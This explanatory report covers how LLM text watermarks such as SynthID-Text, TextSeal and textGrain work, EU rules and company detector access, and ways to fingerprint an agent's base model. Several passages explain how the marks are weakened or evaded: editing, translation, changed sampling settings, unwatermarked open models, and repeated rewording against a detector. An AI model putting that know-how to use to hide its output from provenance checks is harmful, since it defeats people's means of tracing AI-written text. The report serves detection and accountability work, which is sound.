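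With a single layer, a hundred even choices would give an average of 62.5 ones, 2.5 standard deviations above the 50 expected without a watermark. In the same case, Aaronson's score would average 5 standard deviations above its unwatermarked value. Extra layers add evidence, but each adds less than the one before because earlier layers have removed some of the uncertainty. The winner has value 1 in about 61% of cases in the second layer, compared with 62.5% in the first.

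Adding layers also reduces variety. One layer that favours "earned" over "made" gives "earned" a probability of 75%, so "made" can still appear. A second layer that also favours "earned" raises the probability to 94%. With many layers, the key largely determines the word, as in Aaronson's scheme.

The simplest detector averages the values of the text's tokens across all layers. Google DeepMind's published code also includes a weighted-average detector and a Bayesian one. The Bayesian detector needs training on marked and unmarked text, and can return "uncertain" as well as "watermarked" or "not watermarked". According to Google's developer page, models with the same tokeniser can share a watermark and a detector if the detector's training data includes examples from each model.

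### Repeated contexts and the live test

Suppose the words "at the end of the" occur twice in an answer, and both times "day" and "month" are equally likely to come next. An ordinary model would pick the same word both times in half of all answers. Under Aaronson's scheme, the model would always pick the same word both times, because the same recent tokens produce the same random numbers. The scheme therefore preserves the probability of each word on its own but changes the probability of the answer as a whole.

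Dathathri and colleagues fix this with repeated-context masking. The system keeps a list of the short runs of tokens it has already used to generate random numbers. When one comes up again in the same answer, the system draws the next token without a watermark. Averaged over keys, each complete answer is then exactly as likely as it would be without watermarking.

Masking leaves some tokens unmarked, which weakens the signal in text that often repeats itself, such as code and long chains of reasoning. Sander and colleagues left masking out of most of their TextSeal tests because runs of three or more tokens rarely recur in ordinary answers.

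Dathathri and colleagues also tested SynthID-Text on people using Gemini. They sent a random share of requests to a watermarked version, compared how often users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down over nearly 20 million responses, and found no statistically significant difference. With a sample that large, the result is good evidence against a general drop in satisfaction. But people rating a single answer can't tell whether others received a very similar one, and they may not notice a wrong date. Sander and colleagues also found no perceptible difference in quality in a smaller test of TextSeal, which used 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages.

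### What "distortion-free" and "undetectable" guarantee

Researchers use "distortion-free" for guarantees of different strength. In the TextSeal paper, it means that each token keeps its probability on average over keys, which Aaronson's scheme achieves even without masking. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) uses the term to mean that the watermark preserves the distribution over whole texts.

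The watermark's key is a long, fixed list of random numbers, which the system uses in order. The numbers don't depend on the recent tokens, so repeating a phrase doesn't repeat the numbers. To test a text, the detector slides the text along the list to find the best fit, then compares that fit with the fit to other random lists. If someone deletes a sentence, the words after it still match a later part of the list.

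The guarantee covers one text no longer than the list, but not a second answer to the same prompt. If both answers start at the same place in the list, they are identical. Choosing the starting point at random helps, but a prompt still can't have more different answers than there are starting points.

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) defines a stronger property. A watermark is undetectable if nobody without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original with any realistic amount of computing, even after sending many prompts and comparing all the answers. The term is slightly misleading, since the key holder is supposed to detect the watermark. Aaronson's scheme is not undetectable in this sense, because anyone can ask the same question twice and see the same answer.

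Christ and colleagues avoid such repetition by drawing the opening of an answer with ordinary random numbers. Once the opening contains enough surprise, the system combines it with the key to produce the random numbers for the text that follows. Two answers almost never share an opening of this kind, so they almost never share random numbers. The measure of surprise is empirical entropy:

$$-\log_2 p(x)$$

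where $p(x)$ is the model's probability for the text it actually wrote. Each choice between two equally likely words adds one bit.

The detector works if the text contains an unbroken stretch with enough empirical entropy. Christ and colleagues argue that empirical entropy grows roughly in proportion to length, so a long essay usually has enough. Dana's short replies might end before the watermark begins. Undetectability also doesn't protect the watermark against editing. Changing a word in the unmarked opening gives the detector the wrong starting point for all the later text that depended on it.

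Neither guarantee makes a watermark easy to find in a short or edited text. A company that serves millions of people also wants its regenerate button to produce a different answer. Two designs from 2026 address this problem in different ways.

### TextSeal's two keys

TextSeal, from Meta, follows Aaronson's rule but has two secret keys. For each token, it picks one key at random, choosing the second with probability α, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. At α = 0, the scheme is the same as Aaronson's.

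When two words are equally likely and α = 0.5, the two keys favour the same word half the time. When they disagree, either word can appear. Two answers that are identical up to that point therefore have the same next word 75% of the time, compared with 50% for an unmarked model and 100% under Aaronson's scheme. Over a whole paragraph, these occasional differences lead to different answers.

The detector has no record of which key produced each token, so it calculates Aaronson's score under both keys and averages the two scores. In the example of 100 even choices, the expected score falls from 150 to 125. Averaging also reduces the standard deviation of unmarked text's scores from 10 to 7.1. The expected score of watermarked text is therefore 3.5 standard deviations above the unmarked average instead of 5.

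Sander and colleagues recover some of the lost strength by giving more weight to tokens at positions where the model had several plausible options. A smaller language model estimates the entropy at each position, and the weights range from 0.1 for the most predictable token in the text to 1 for the least predictable. If the estimates are poor, for instance because the smaller model lacks the system prompt, the test becomes less sensitive but doesn't produce more false accusations.

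Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, later removed the averaging. They convert the two keys' numbers for each token to values on a bell curve, $G^{(1)}$ and $G^{(2)}$, and merge them before choosing the token:

$$G^* = \frac{G^{(1)}+G^{(2)}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \tilde{r} = \Phi\left(\rho\,G^* + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta\right)$$

Here η is fresh random noise, and Φ converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. The system then applies Aaronson's rule to that number. At ρ = 1 the keys alone determine this number, and at ρ = 0 there is no watermark. The detector scores $G^*$ directly, so it no longer has to include numbers from a key that didn't influence the token. Variety now comes from the noise instead of from switching keys. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published in December 2026, also uses several hidden keys and offers this kind of mixing as an option.

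### textGrain's limit on lost freedom

OpenAI's textGrain sets an explicit limit, β, on the share of each token's entropy (the model's freedom in choosing that token) that the watermark may use. At β = 0 there is no watermark. Li and colleagues introduced textGrain in October 2026 in a technical report, *textGrain: Entropy-Calibrated Watermarking for Language Model Text*.

Li Xiang, the report's first author, gave the journalist Fan Xiaoli (樊晓丽, 2026) a simplified example in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. After "The weather today is very", the model gives "warm" and "cold" a 50% probability each. Half of the keys raise "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Across all keys, the average probability of "warm" is still 50%, and the system can write either word with any key.

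An even choice has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the watermark uses 0.12 bits, or 12% of the available entropy. Two answers would have the same word here 58% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from an unmarked model.

The full method has to do this for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe it as follows:

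1. The key and the recent tokens divide the vocabulary into *B* blocks. They also fill a table that has *B* rows and *m* columns with random values.
2. The system adds up the model's probabilities within each block.
3. It spreads each block's probability across the columns, putting as much as it can where the random values are high. Every column must receive the same total.
4. It selects one column, draws a block according to that column's probabilities, and then draws a token within the block in the model's original proportions.

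In Li's example, step 3 could produce this table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| cold | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Each row adds up to the model's 50%, so the probabilities are right on average. If the system selects column 1, the probability of "warm" is 0.35 / 0.5, or 70%.

Step 3 is an optimal transport problem, a type of mathematical problem about moving quantities from one set of places to another as efficiently as possible. With π for the table of probabilities, *G* for the random values and *P* for the model's probabilities, the system solves

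$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{b,j}\pi(b,j)\,G_{bj} \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,P^{\text{blk}}\otimes \tfrac{1}{m}\right) \le \beta\,H(P)$$

The left side of the condition measures how much knowing the column helps someone guess the block, which is the average entropy that the watermark removes. If knowing the column didn't help, every column would have the model's original block probabilities.

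To test a text, the detector finds the table entry for each token's block and column, converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and adds up the same logarithm as in Aaronson's test. If a run of recent tokens repeats, the detector counts only its first occurrence.

In *TextSeal2*, Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free watermark can produce more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. A false positive rate of one in a thousand requires about 10 bits of evidence. A text would need at least 80 or so choices like the one between "warm" and "cold", at 0.12 bits each, to supply that much, and most tokens offer less freedom than that. Li also told Fan that settings tuned for English do not carry over directly to Chinese, because the two languages differ in vocabulary and in how predictable their text is.

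Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that textGrain's watermark is harder to detect than Aaronson's when the model is nearly certain of most tokens. They consider longer and longer texts in which the model also becomes more certain, and work out how many tokens must differ from the model's most likely choice for the watermark to stay detectable. In unedited text, Aaronson's scheme only needs that number to keep growing with the text's length, while textGrain with a fixed number of columns needs it to grow faster than the square root of the length. For 10,000 tokens, that suggests roughly a hundred such tokens for textGrain and a handful for Aaronson's scheme, though the theorem doesn't give exact thresholds.

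The difference comes from rare words. Under Aaronson's rule, a "cat" with a 1% probability is chosen only if its random number is extremely close to 1, so it adds about 5.2 to the score on average, instead of 1. In textGrain, a column can raise a block's probability by at most a factor of *m*, so a rare word can't provide such strong evidence. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a scheme that removes the same amount of entropy but remains detectable where textGrain is not. The weaker detection therefore comes from the limited number of columns, not from the entropy limit. More columns help up to a point, but they increase the computation needed to generate each token.

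In ordinary prose, the difference seems small. Sander and colleagues compared several schemes on answers to everyday questions from the open model Qwen3.5-9B, after adjusting each one to give equally varied answers. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the tests caught these shares of 200-token answers:

| Scheme | Answers detected |
|---|---|
| TextSeal | 81% |
| SynthID-Text | 89% |
| textGrain | 89% |
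| TextSeal2 | 91% |

The last three are too close to rank because their margins of error are two to four points. TextSeal's lower figure is consistent with the loss from averaging two keys.

### What the generator and detector need

As with green lists, whoever runs the model has to add the watermark, and the detector needs the same tokeniser but not the model or the prompt. The schemes differ in their other requirements:

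| Scheme | Needed to add the watermark | Needed to test a text |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | One key and the model's probabilities | The key and the number of recent tokens used |
| SynthID-Text | One key, the number of layers and the model's probabilities | The key and the number of layers; training examples for the Bayesian detector |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | A long list of random numbers and the model's probabilities | The same list |
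| Christ and colleagues | One key and the model's probabilities | The key and an intact stretch with enough empirical entropy |
| TextSeal | Two keys and the model's probabilities | Both keys; a small language model for the weighted version |
| textGrain | One key, the block and column settings, β and the model's probabilities | The key and the block and column settings, but not β |

The time these watermarks add to generation varies more than the table suggests. TextSeal adds at most 0.3% to sampling time. textGrain has to solve its transport problem after the model produces probabilities and before work on the next token can begin. This step took 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in Sander and colleagues' implementation and 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds in a minimal version.

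Speculative decoding, which companies use to speed up generation, also interferes with watermarks. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, keeping the acceptable ones and replacing the first it rejects. The replacement must come from a different set of probabilities, and reusing the draft's random numbers for it would distort the text. Earlier schemes therefore switch to fresh random numbers or another key. In Sander and colleagues' experiments, replacements made up about a third of the text, and detection fell to 71% for TextSeal, 67% for textGrain and 50% for SynthID-Text. textGrain's own method for speculative decoding reached 84%, but with 5% fewer tokens generated in each round.

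TextSeal2 keeps the signal by treating Aaronson's rule as a race. Each candidate token runs a random distance, set by the key, at a speed equal to its probability, and the first to finish becomes the draft token. The losers' remaining distances are as random as the original ones, so the system can use them in a second race to choose the replacement. With this method, the test detected 89% of the answers, and the large model accepted as many drafted tokens as it did without a watermark.

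## Who can check a watermark and what a positive result shows

AI companies have begun to watermark text on a large scale because European law now requires some kind of mark. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. Companies had until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

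Article 50(2) doesn't prescribe a technique. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Independent experts drew up the code, which came out in June. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Companies that don't sign have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

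The Code requires most kinds of file to carry both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The Code makes detectors that work without a watermark optional, because its drafters did not consider them mature enough to meet the legal standard.

### Whether short messages need a mark

The Code exempts "very short text" and requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The watermarking rule doesn't define "very short" further, but Freshfields reads it as under 200 tokens. If Dana's five replies have 40 tokens each, each is exempt, and together they total exactly 200, which is still not above the limit. The rule also doesn't specify whether a company should count tokens per reply or across the whole conversation, although a chatbot can write thousands of tokens in short replies.

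Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to watermarking all text from the Claude models that support watermarking. If Dana runs on one of those models, her replies carry the mark, but a single reply may be too short for anyone to detect it.

### Who marks what, and who can test for it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made different choices:

| Company | Text it marks | Who can run the detector |
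|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations such as regulators, police, media and researchers; some business customers checking their own output |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU; API text only if the customer switches the watermark on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |
| Google | Gemini text | Testing requires Google's keys |

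Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, the tournament method. According to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the company applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Anthropic started with models launched from August onwards and has since added the watermark to older ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Its detector is now in private preview.

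On 5 October, OpenAI announced its plans for textGrain, the method that limits how much freedom the watermark uses up. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company planned to extend it to eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks. Customers of its programming interface (API) can switch the watermark on for some models in any country, but it is off by default. The investigator may therefore find no watermark if Dana was built on OpenAI's API, because her builder can avoid it by leaving the default unchanged. Recent Claude models add a watermark automatically.

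Google has watermarked Gemini text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Google DeepMind's published detectors don't work on Gemini text without the keys Google used to mark it.

Signatories to the Code normally have to give the public free access to their detectors. They may make an exception for free-form text because the results are less reliable and could mislead people. Even then, they must give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. The investigator's consumer-protection office would probably qualify, but the volunteers who received the messages would not. Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still can't test for Claude's mark.

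OpenAI says it keeps its text detector off the public web because the detector could miss watermarks or produce false positives. The company does let anyone check images and audio (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). Restricting access also makes evasion harder, because a scammer with unlimited use of a detector could keep rewording a message until the test came back negative.

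The Code also requires signatories to provide a digitally signed copy of a test result on request, with the time of the test and a hash of the submitted text. The investigator could later use this copy to show which text the company had tested. The company must also delete the submitted text immediately after the test.

For now, the investigator has to ask each company separately, which increases the risk of a false alarm. If ten companies each run a test with a false positive rate of 1%, a message written by a person has almost a 10% chance of at least one positive result. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, through a common way of sending queries, a shared detector, or a public signal in the text that identifies the right detector. With any of these options, the investigator still has to count how many tests they have effectively run.

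### How often OpenAI's detector finds the mark

OpenAI tested its detector at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection rates were "substantially lower" for subjects that leave less choice of words, such as mathematics. Anthropic doesn't give comparable rates in either of its explanations of the Claude watermark.

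OpenAI's figures are weaker than those from an outside test of the same method. Sander and colleagues detected textGrain in 89% of 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They used an open model and chose their own settings, while a company's model may be more certain of its next word or carry a weaker watermark.

The results for 200 tokens also allow a rough estimate for a 40-token chat message. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 1% false positive rate puts the threshold 2.3 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. For the test to catch 80% of marked passages, their average score must be about 0.8 standard deviations above the threshold, or 3.2 above the unmarked average. That distance grows with the square root of the length, so for 40 tokens it would be only 1.4, and the test would catch about 18% of messages. The same calculation gives 98% for 400 tokens,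 a little more than the 95% OpenAI measured, so detection seems to depend less on length than the square-root rule implies. A curve fitted to both of OpenAI's figures gives roughly 30% for 40 tokens.

The investigator should therefore test Dana's five replies together and leave out the volunteer's messages, which would dilute the signal. Joining the replies introduces a small error. The detector reconstructs the random numbers from the preceding tokens, and at the start of each reply it would use the end of the previous reply instead of whatever came before during generation.

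Editing does much more damage. Changing 25% of the words reduced OpenAI's detection rate to 17%. The loss is so large because, as with green lists, each replacement also affects the tokens after it. Suppose the watermark depends on the four preceding tokens and an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random. A token still provides evidence only if it and the four before it have all survived, and the chance of that is

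$$0.75^5 \approx 0.24$$

Only about a quarter of the signal remains, even though three-quarters of the words are still the model's own. This estimate assumes scattered edits and a context of four tokens, which OpenAI may not have chosen. Real edits tend to come in clusters, which do less damage. Replacing ten words in a row would spoil those ten and the next four, while replacing ten widely separated words would spoil fifty.

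### What a positive result means

A positive result means the company's model was probably involved in writing the text, but how probable this is depends on the base rate, as with any detector. At OpenAI's rates for 200-token psychology passages, fewer than half of positive results would be correct if 1% of tested chats had the watermark, and about 95% would be correct if 20% had it.

Even a correct positive result doesn't show that the model composed the message. Anthropic says its test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that writes its own releases and has Claude clean up, format or translate them. The risk depends on the task. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and the corrections may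 be too few to detect. In a translation, Claude chooses every word, so the whole text carries the watermark.

Translation seriously complicates the investigator's task. A person who doesn't speak English could write all of Dana's messages in another language and have Claude translate them. The result would be positive, even though Dana was not a bot. Watermark detection therefore doesn't quite answer the original question of whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

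A positive result also doesn't identify an account. According to Anthropic, neither its watermark nor its key contains anything that reveals the user, the organisation or the chat. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found a watermark, with no information about the user or the prompt. A company could build a watermark that encodes an identity, but these tests don't reveal one. If text from both Dana and Lukas tested positive for Claude, the investigator would know that both operators had probably used Claude, as a very large number of other people have.

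### Why a negative result means so little

Anthropic's detector can't show that a person or another company's model wrote a text. Other companies use different keys and sometimes different methods. Claude's output may also test negative if it is very short, or if someone has paraphrased it, translated it or mixed it with other writing.

An operator can sometimes weaken the watermark by changing a setting. On six older Claude models, including Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic warns that text may not reliably carry the mark if a developer changes the temperature or either of two related sampling settings. An operator might change the temperature just to make Dana sound livelier.

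Open-weight models are the largest gap, because anyone who runs one can leave the watermark out. The law doesn't close this gap, because Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems, and a developer that only releases a model can choose whether to follow the Code. The Code encourages such developers to build watermarking into their models, but a criminal can use a model without it.

An invented example shows how little a negative result would change the investigator's view. Suppose the investigator thinks there is an 80% chance that Dana is a bot, and that a quarter of such bots run on models with OpenAI's watermark. The test catches 80% of watermarked chats and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. After a negative result, the chance that Dana is a bot falls only to 76%, because most bots would test negative too.

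### Searching a company's stored outputs

A company could also keep a copy of what its model writes and search the copies later. Krishna and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a defence against paraphrasing. Given a suspicious passage, the company finds the stored output closest in meaning and reports a match if the two are similar enough. Paraphrasing can destroy a watermark by changing the words, but it usually leaves the meaning intact. The method also works on text without a watermark.

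The story about Dana's uncle would suit this kind of search because few other outputs would contain the same relative, platform and sequence of events. "Nice to meet you!" would match a huge number of stored replies to unrelated people. A larger collection is more likely to contain a chance match, so a company with hundreds of millions of users would need a stricter threshold than a small one.

Under the European Commission's Code, logging is an optional addition to watermarking and can't replace it. The Code suggests direct logging for text, but its restrictions would limit the use of logging against scammers. A signatory may log only the output for this purpose, not the prompt, and must let its customers control what it logs and how long it keeps the records. Dana's operator would be one of those customers and could presumably keep her replies out of the log.

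A match would show that the company's model had produced very similar text. It would identify the customer only if another record linked that output to an account, and the investigator would normally need legal authority to obtain that record. An operator who runs an open model at home leaves no company logs to search.

### Looking for Claude's watermark without the key

People without access to a detector may still want to know whether a company has added the watermark it promised. They can investigate the model itself by sending it as many prompts as their budget allows. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to answer this question for Claude using a published test.

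The test relies on the fact that the same few preceding tokens always lead SynthID-Text to favour the same words. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model to copy the start of a sentence that ends in a run of digits, such as "I ate 3333", and complete it with a random word from a list of four fruits.
2. Repeat the request many times with each of ten sentence openings and nine digits, which gives 90 combinations.
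3. For each opening, work out which digits make a particular fruit more or less common.
4. Check whether the same digit shifts the choice in the same direction across many of the openings.

If the model tends to choose peaches after "I ate", that tendency affects all nine digits and cancels out in step 3. A watermark that depends on the recent tokens should produce a shift that follows the digit, whatever the opening. Desyatirikov first tried the test on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The test's score, roughly the number of openings that shift together, was 9 with SynthID-Text and 1 without a watermark.

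On Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked, the test found no sign of a watermark in ten configurations. Desyatirikov changed the length of the digit run, the list of words and the way of sending requests. In one configuration, the model almost always picked the same word, which left the watermark nothing to influence. In the others, the choices were varied enough for a watermark to shift them.

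A small difference in software could explain these results. SynthID-Text doesn't watermark a token if it has already used the same preceding tokens to watermark another token in the same answer. In the published code, the record of used tokens starts empty. If a company fills it with the prompt, the digits that the model copies from the prompt count as already used, and the fruit that follows carries no watermark. When Desyatirikov made this change to Qwen, the score fell from 9 to 1, the same as for the unwatermarked model. The watermark was still active elsewhere, but collecting more answers wouldn't have helped the test detect it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

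Avoiding the copying caused other problems. When Desyatirikov described the digits in words, for example as twelve copies of the digit 3, Qwen's choice of fruit changed with the digit even without a watermark. Another version asked for two lines and compared the second choices. It worked on Qwen but gave a false positive on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no watermark at the time. Asking for the same or a different number on line two had already influenced the fruit Claude chose on line one, and Claude avoided repeating that fruit on line two.

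The final version presented a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked Claude to write it without the spaces. Only the last digit varied. For each last digit, Desyatirikov calculated the share of one fruit, adjusted for the opening, and then subtracted the lowest share from the highest. In September the difference was 0.57 for Fable. It was 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.07 for Haiku 4.5, neither of which had a watermark then.

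The main statistical test also found a shift on Fable and none on the other two models. But Desyatirikov had decided in advance that a positive finding would not count if refusals were concentrated on particular digits. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and in the first round the number of refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit. If the filter tended to remove answers with a particular fruit, that alone could have created the pattern. The refusal rates didn't track the shift, and the pattern still appeared in combinations with few refusals. Desyatirikov nevertheless kept to the plan and recorded the result as inconclusive.

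By 8 November, Anthropic had listed Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as watermarked too. This unintentionally allowed a better comparison, because Desyatirikov could send them the same prompts again. This time, no model refused any request.

| Model | Month | Listed as watermarked | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 0.57 |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 0.12 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 0.47 |
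| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 0.07 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 0.13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.48 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.39 |

The change in Sonnet 5 is the strongest evidence of a watermark. The digits that favoured a fruit on Sonnet 5 were largely the same as on Fable (correlation 0.86), and the two newer models showed a similar pattern. Models sharing a watermark key would behave this way. If they share a key, a positive result from Anthropic's detector may not reveal which Claude model was involved.

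The size of the shift alone would have been much weaker evidence. Another open model, Qwen3-8B, had a range of 0.59 on this test with no watermark. Such variation could explain Fable's result in September, but it can't easily explain why Sonnet 5 changed between September and November. The main statistical test on Sonnet 5 was inconclusive under Desyatirikov's rules, although Sonnet 5.5 passed it.

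The Haiku 4.5 result remains unexplained. Desyatirikov used the default sampling settings, so changed settings can't be the reason. An earlier copy of Anthropic's table had fewer ticks for this model, so the watermark was probably very new at the time of the test and may not have been fully rolled out.

The ten null results on Fable ruled out only a watermark that this test could have detected, so they didn't show that Anthropic had failed to keep its promise. To learn more from a null result, a tester has to show that the same procedure finds a known watermark, that more than one output was plausible at the point of measurement, and that the watermark was active there. A larger sample can't make up for a failure on any of these points. In Desyatirikov's experiments on Qwen, a watermark with a single tournament layer went largely undetected even with 1,000 answers per combination, while one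 with two layers was detected every time with ten.

The investigator couldn't use this method on Dana or Lukas anyway. Lukas's account no longer replies, and the final test on Fable used almost 5,000 answers to strange requests about digits and fruit. Dana's operator would notice long before the investigator had collected that many.

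## Identifying the base model behind an agent

An investigator can identify an agent's base model without a watermark by using differences between models that nobody planned. Developers train their models on different text and reward different kinds of answer, so each model favours certain words, punctuation, lengths and layouts. For example, one model might answer a question about a fee with a single sentence, and another with a bulleted list and a closing question.

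Word choice alone is very informative. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on replies from five companies' models. The classifier distinguished the companies with 97% accuracy, and vocabulary was one of the strong signals.

The differences also appear in the probabilities that the models assign to text. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) collected 50 answers from each of four open models and measured the probability that each model assigned to every answer. Each model generally gave its highest probabilities to its own answers.

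Models from the same family are harder to separate. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measured the distances between the outputs of 13 models and found that the models usually clustered by family rather than by size. They suggest that training data matters more than size in making outputs similar.

Asking an agent which model it runs on seldom works. An agent with the persona Dana will answer "Dana", and many models give the wrong name even without a persona. In the tests reported in *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), OpenChat 3.5 called itself ChatGPT, Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, and only one model gave its exact version. Wrong names usually come from training on text generated by other companies' models.

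### Choosing questions that separate models

LLMmap sends eight fixed questions to an application and identifies the model from the answers. A good question produces different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts. "What's your name?" fails the second condition because an operator can change the name. "Who created you?" works better, even when the answer is false, because a model tends to give the same false answer under many prompts.

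Pasquini and colleagues wrote about 50 questions, some with ChatGPT's help, and used a greedy search to find eight that worked well together. The candidates included:

- questions about the model's training, such as the date of its last update
- harmful requests, because models word their refusals differently
- questions about ethics or climate change, which lead to longer answers
- messages that mix several languages

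A question that does poorly alone can still earn a place if it separates two models that the others confuse.

A small neural network then classifies the answers. An existing text-embedding model turns each question and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers. The network compresses each question-answer pair to 384 numbers, combines the eight pairs without regard to their order, and chooses one of 42 model versions.

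Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on many simulated applications. They varied the temperature, used 60 system prompts, and had some applications retrieve documents or reason step by step before answering. The network therefore had to learn features that persist across these changes. It identified the correct model version more than 95% of the time.

The investigator could ask Dana eight questions, but not these eight, because a request for bomb-making instructions in the middle of a friendly chat would alert anyone watching the account.

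### Testing whether an interface serves the claimed model

A customer who pays for a particular model has a simpler problem, because they only need to check whether they are getting that model. Model equality testing compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the company's interface and one from a trusted copy of the model. If the same model produced both sets, answers from different sets should resemble each other as much as answers from the same set do.

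Gao and colleagues measure this with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For each prompt, with *P* for the trusted answers and *Q* for the interface's answers, it is

$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k}(P,P) + \overline{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\overline{k}(P,Q)$$

where $\overline{k}$ is the average similarity between two answers. Their preferred measure of similarity, based on the Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character.

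Suppose the trusted copy answers "cat" and "car" and the interface answers "dog" and "dot". The answers within each pair match in two positions. Across the pairs, only the "t" in "cat" and "dot" matches, so the average similarity over the four comparisons is 0.25. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5. To check whether a value this large could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and count how often the groups differ at least as much.

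Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short Wikipedia extract, and about ten answers to each. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected a median of 77.4% of models altered by watermarking or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money). When they replaced one model with another, the test always detected the swap, except within the Llama family. It detected about three-quarters of swaps between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

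They then tested 31 commercial interfaces, run by nine companies, that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had released. The false positive rate was at most 1% per interface, so fewer than one of the 31 would be expected to fail by chance. All of Perplexity's interfaces failed and all of Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and adds that the company didn't see the research before publication.

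A failure doesn't necessarily mean the company substituted another model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers looked like Llama's with less random variation, which a change in settings might produce. A pass isn't conclusive either, because a dishonest provider can train a cheaper model to imitate a better one's answers, as Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) show in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*.

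The test needs only text from the interface and the trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts it with a method by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the interface but also needs the trusted copy's logits. Neither method suits Dana, because her hidden prompt changes her answers, so she would differ from a trusted copy of her own base model. She is also unlikely to answer 250 requests to continue Wikipedia paragraphs.

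### Starting from the agent's own answers

Li and colleagues argue that earlier methods rely too heavily on finding questions whose answers don't depend on the system prompt. Their method, AdaptPrint, uses the agent's answers as part of the test:

1. Ask the agent a question about its own subject and save the answer.
2. Put the same question to every candidate model and compare the answers.
3. Give each candidate the first part of the agent's answer, have it continue, and compare the continuation with what the agent actually wrote. Do this from three starting points and keep the best two scores.
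4. Ask the agent a follow-up question. Put it to the candidates too, along with the original question and the agent's answer.
5. Add up the similarity scores and choose the candidate with the highest total.

Step 3 is the most original part. If Dana wrote half a paragraph about night shifts, that half already contains her tone and persona, so a candidate model can continue it the same way without her system prompt. The comparison measures both similarity of meaning and overlap in short word sequences.

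Li and colleagues ran 12 target models under 18 system prompts, including some for shopping, medical and coding assistants. They also retested the older methods. These are the shares of cases in which each method's first choice was correct:

| Candidates | Reference answers for the older methods | Model equality testing | LLMmap | AdaptPrint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | One general prompt | 7.5% | 36.6% | 80.6% |
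| 12 | The other system prompts | 4.2% | 57.4% | 87.0% |

LLMmap's 36.6% is far below its original result of more than 95%. The comparison put LLMmap at a disadvantage because its reference answers all came from a single general prompt. With more varied references it reached 57.4%, although a shorter list of candidates also helped. Model equality testing did worst, but Gao and colleagues designed it to check one claimed model, not to choose among many.

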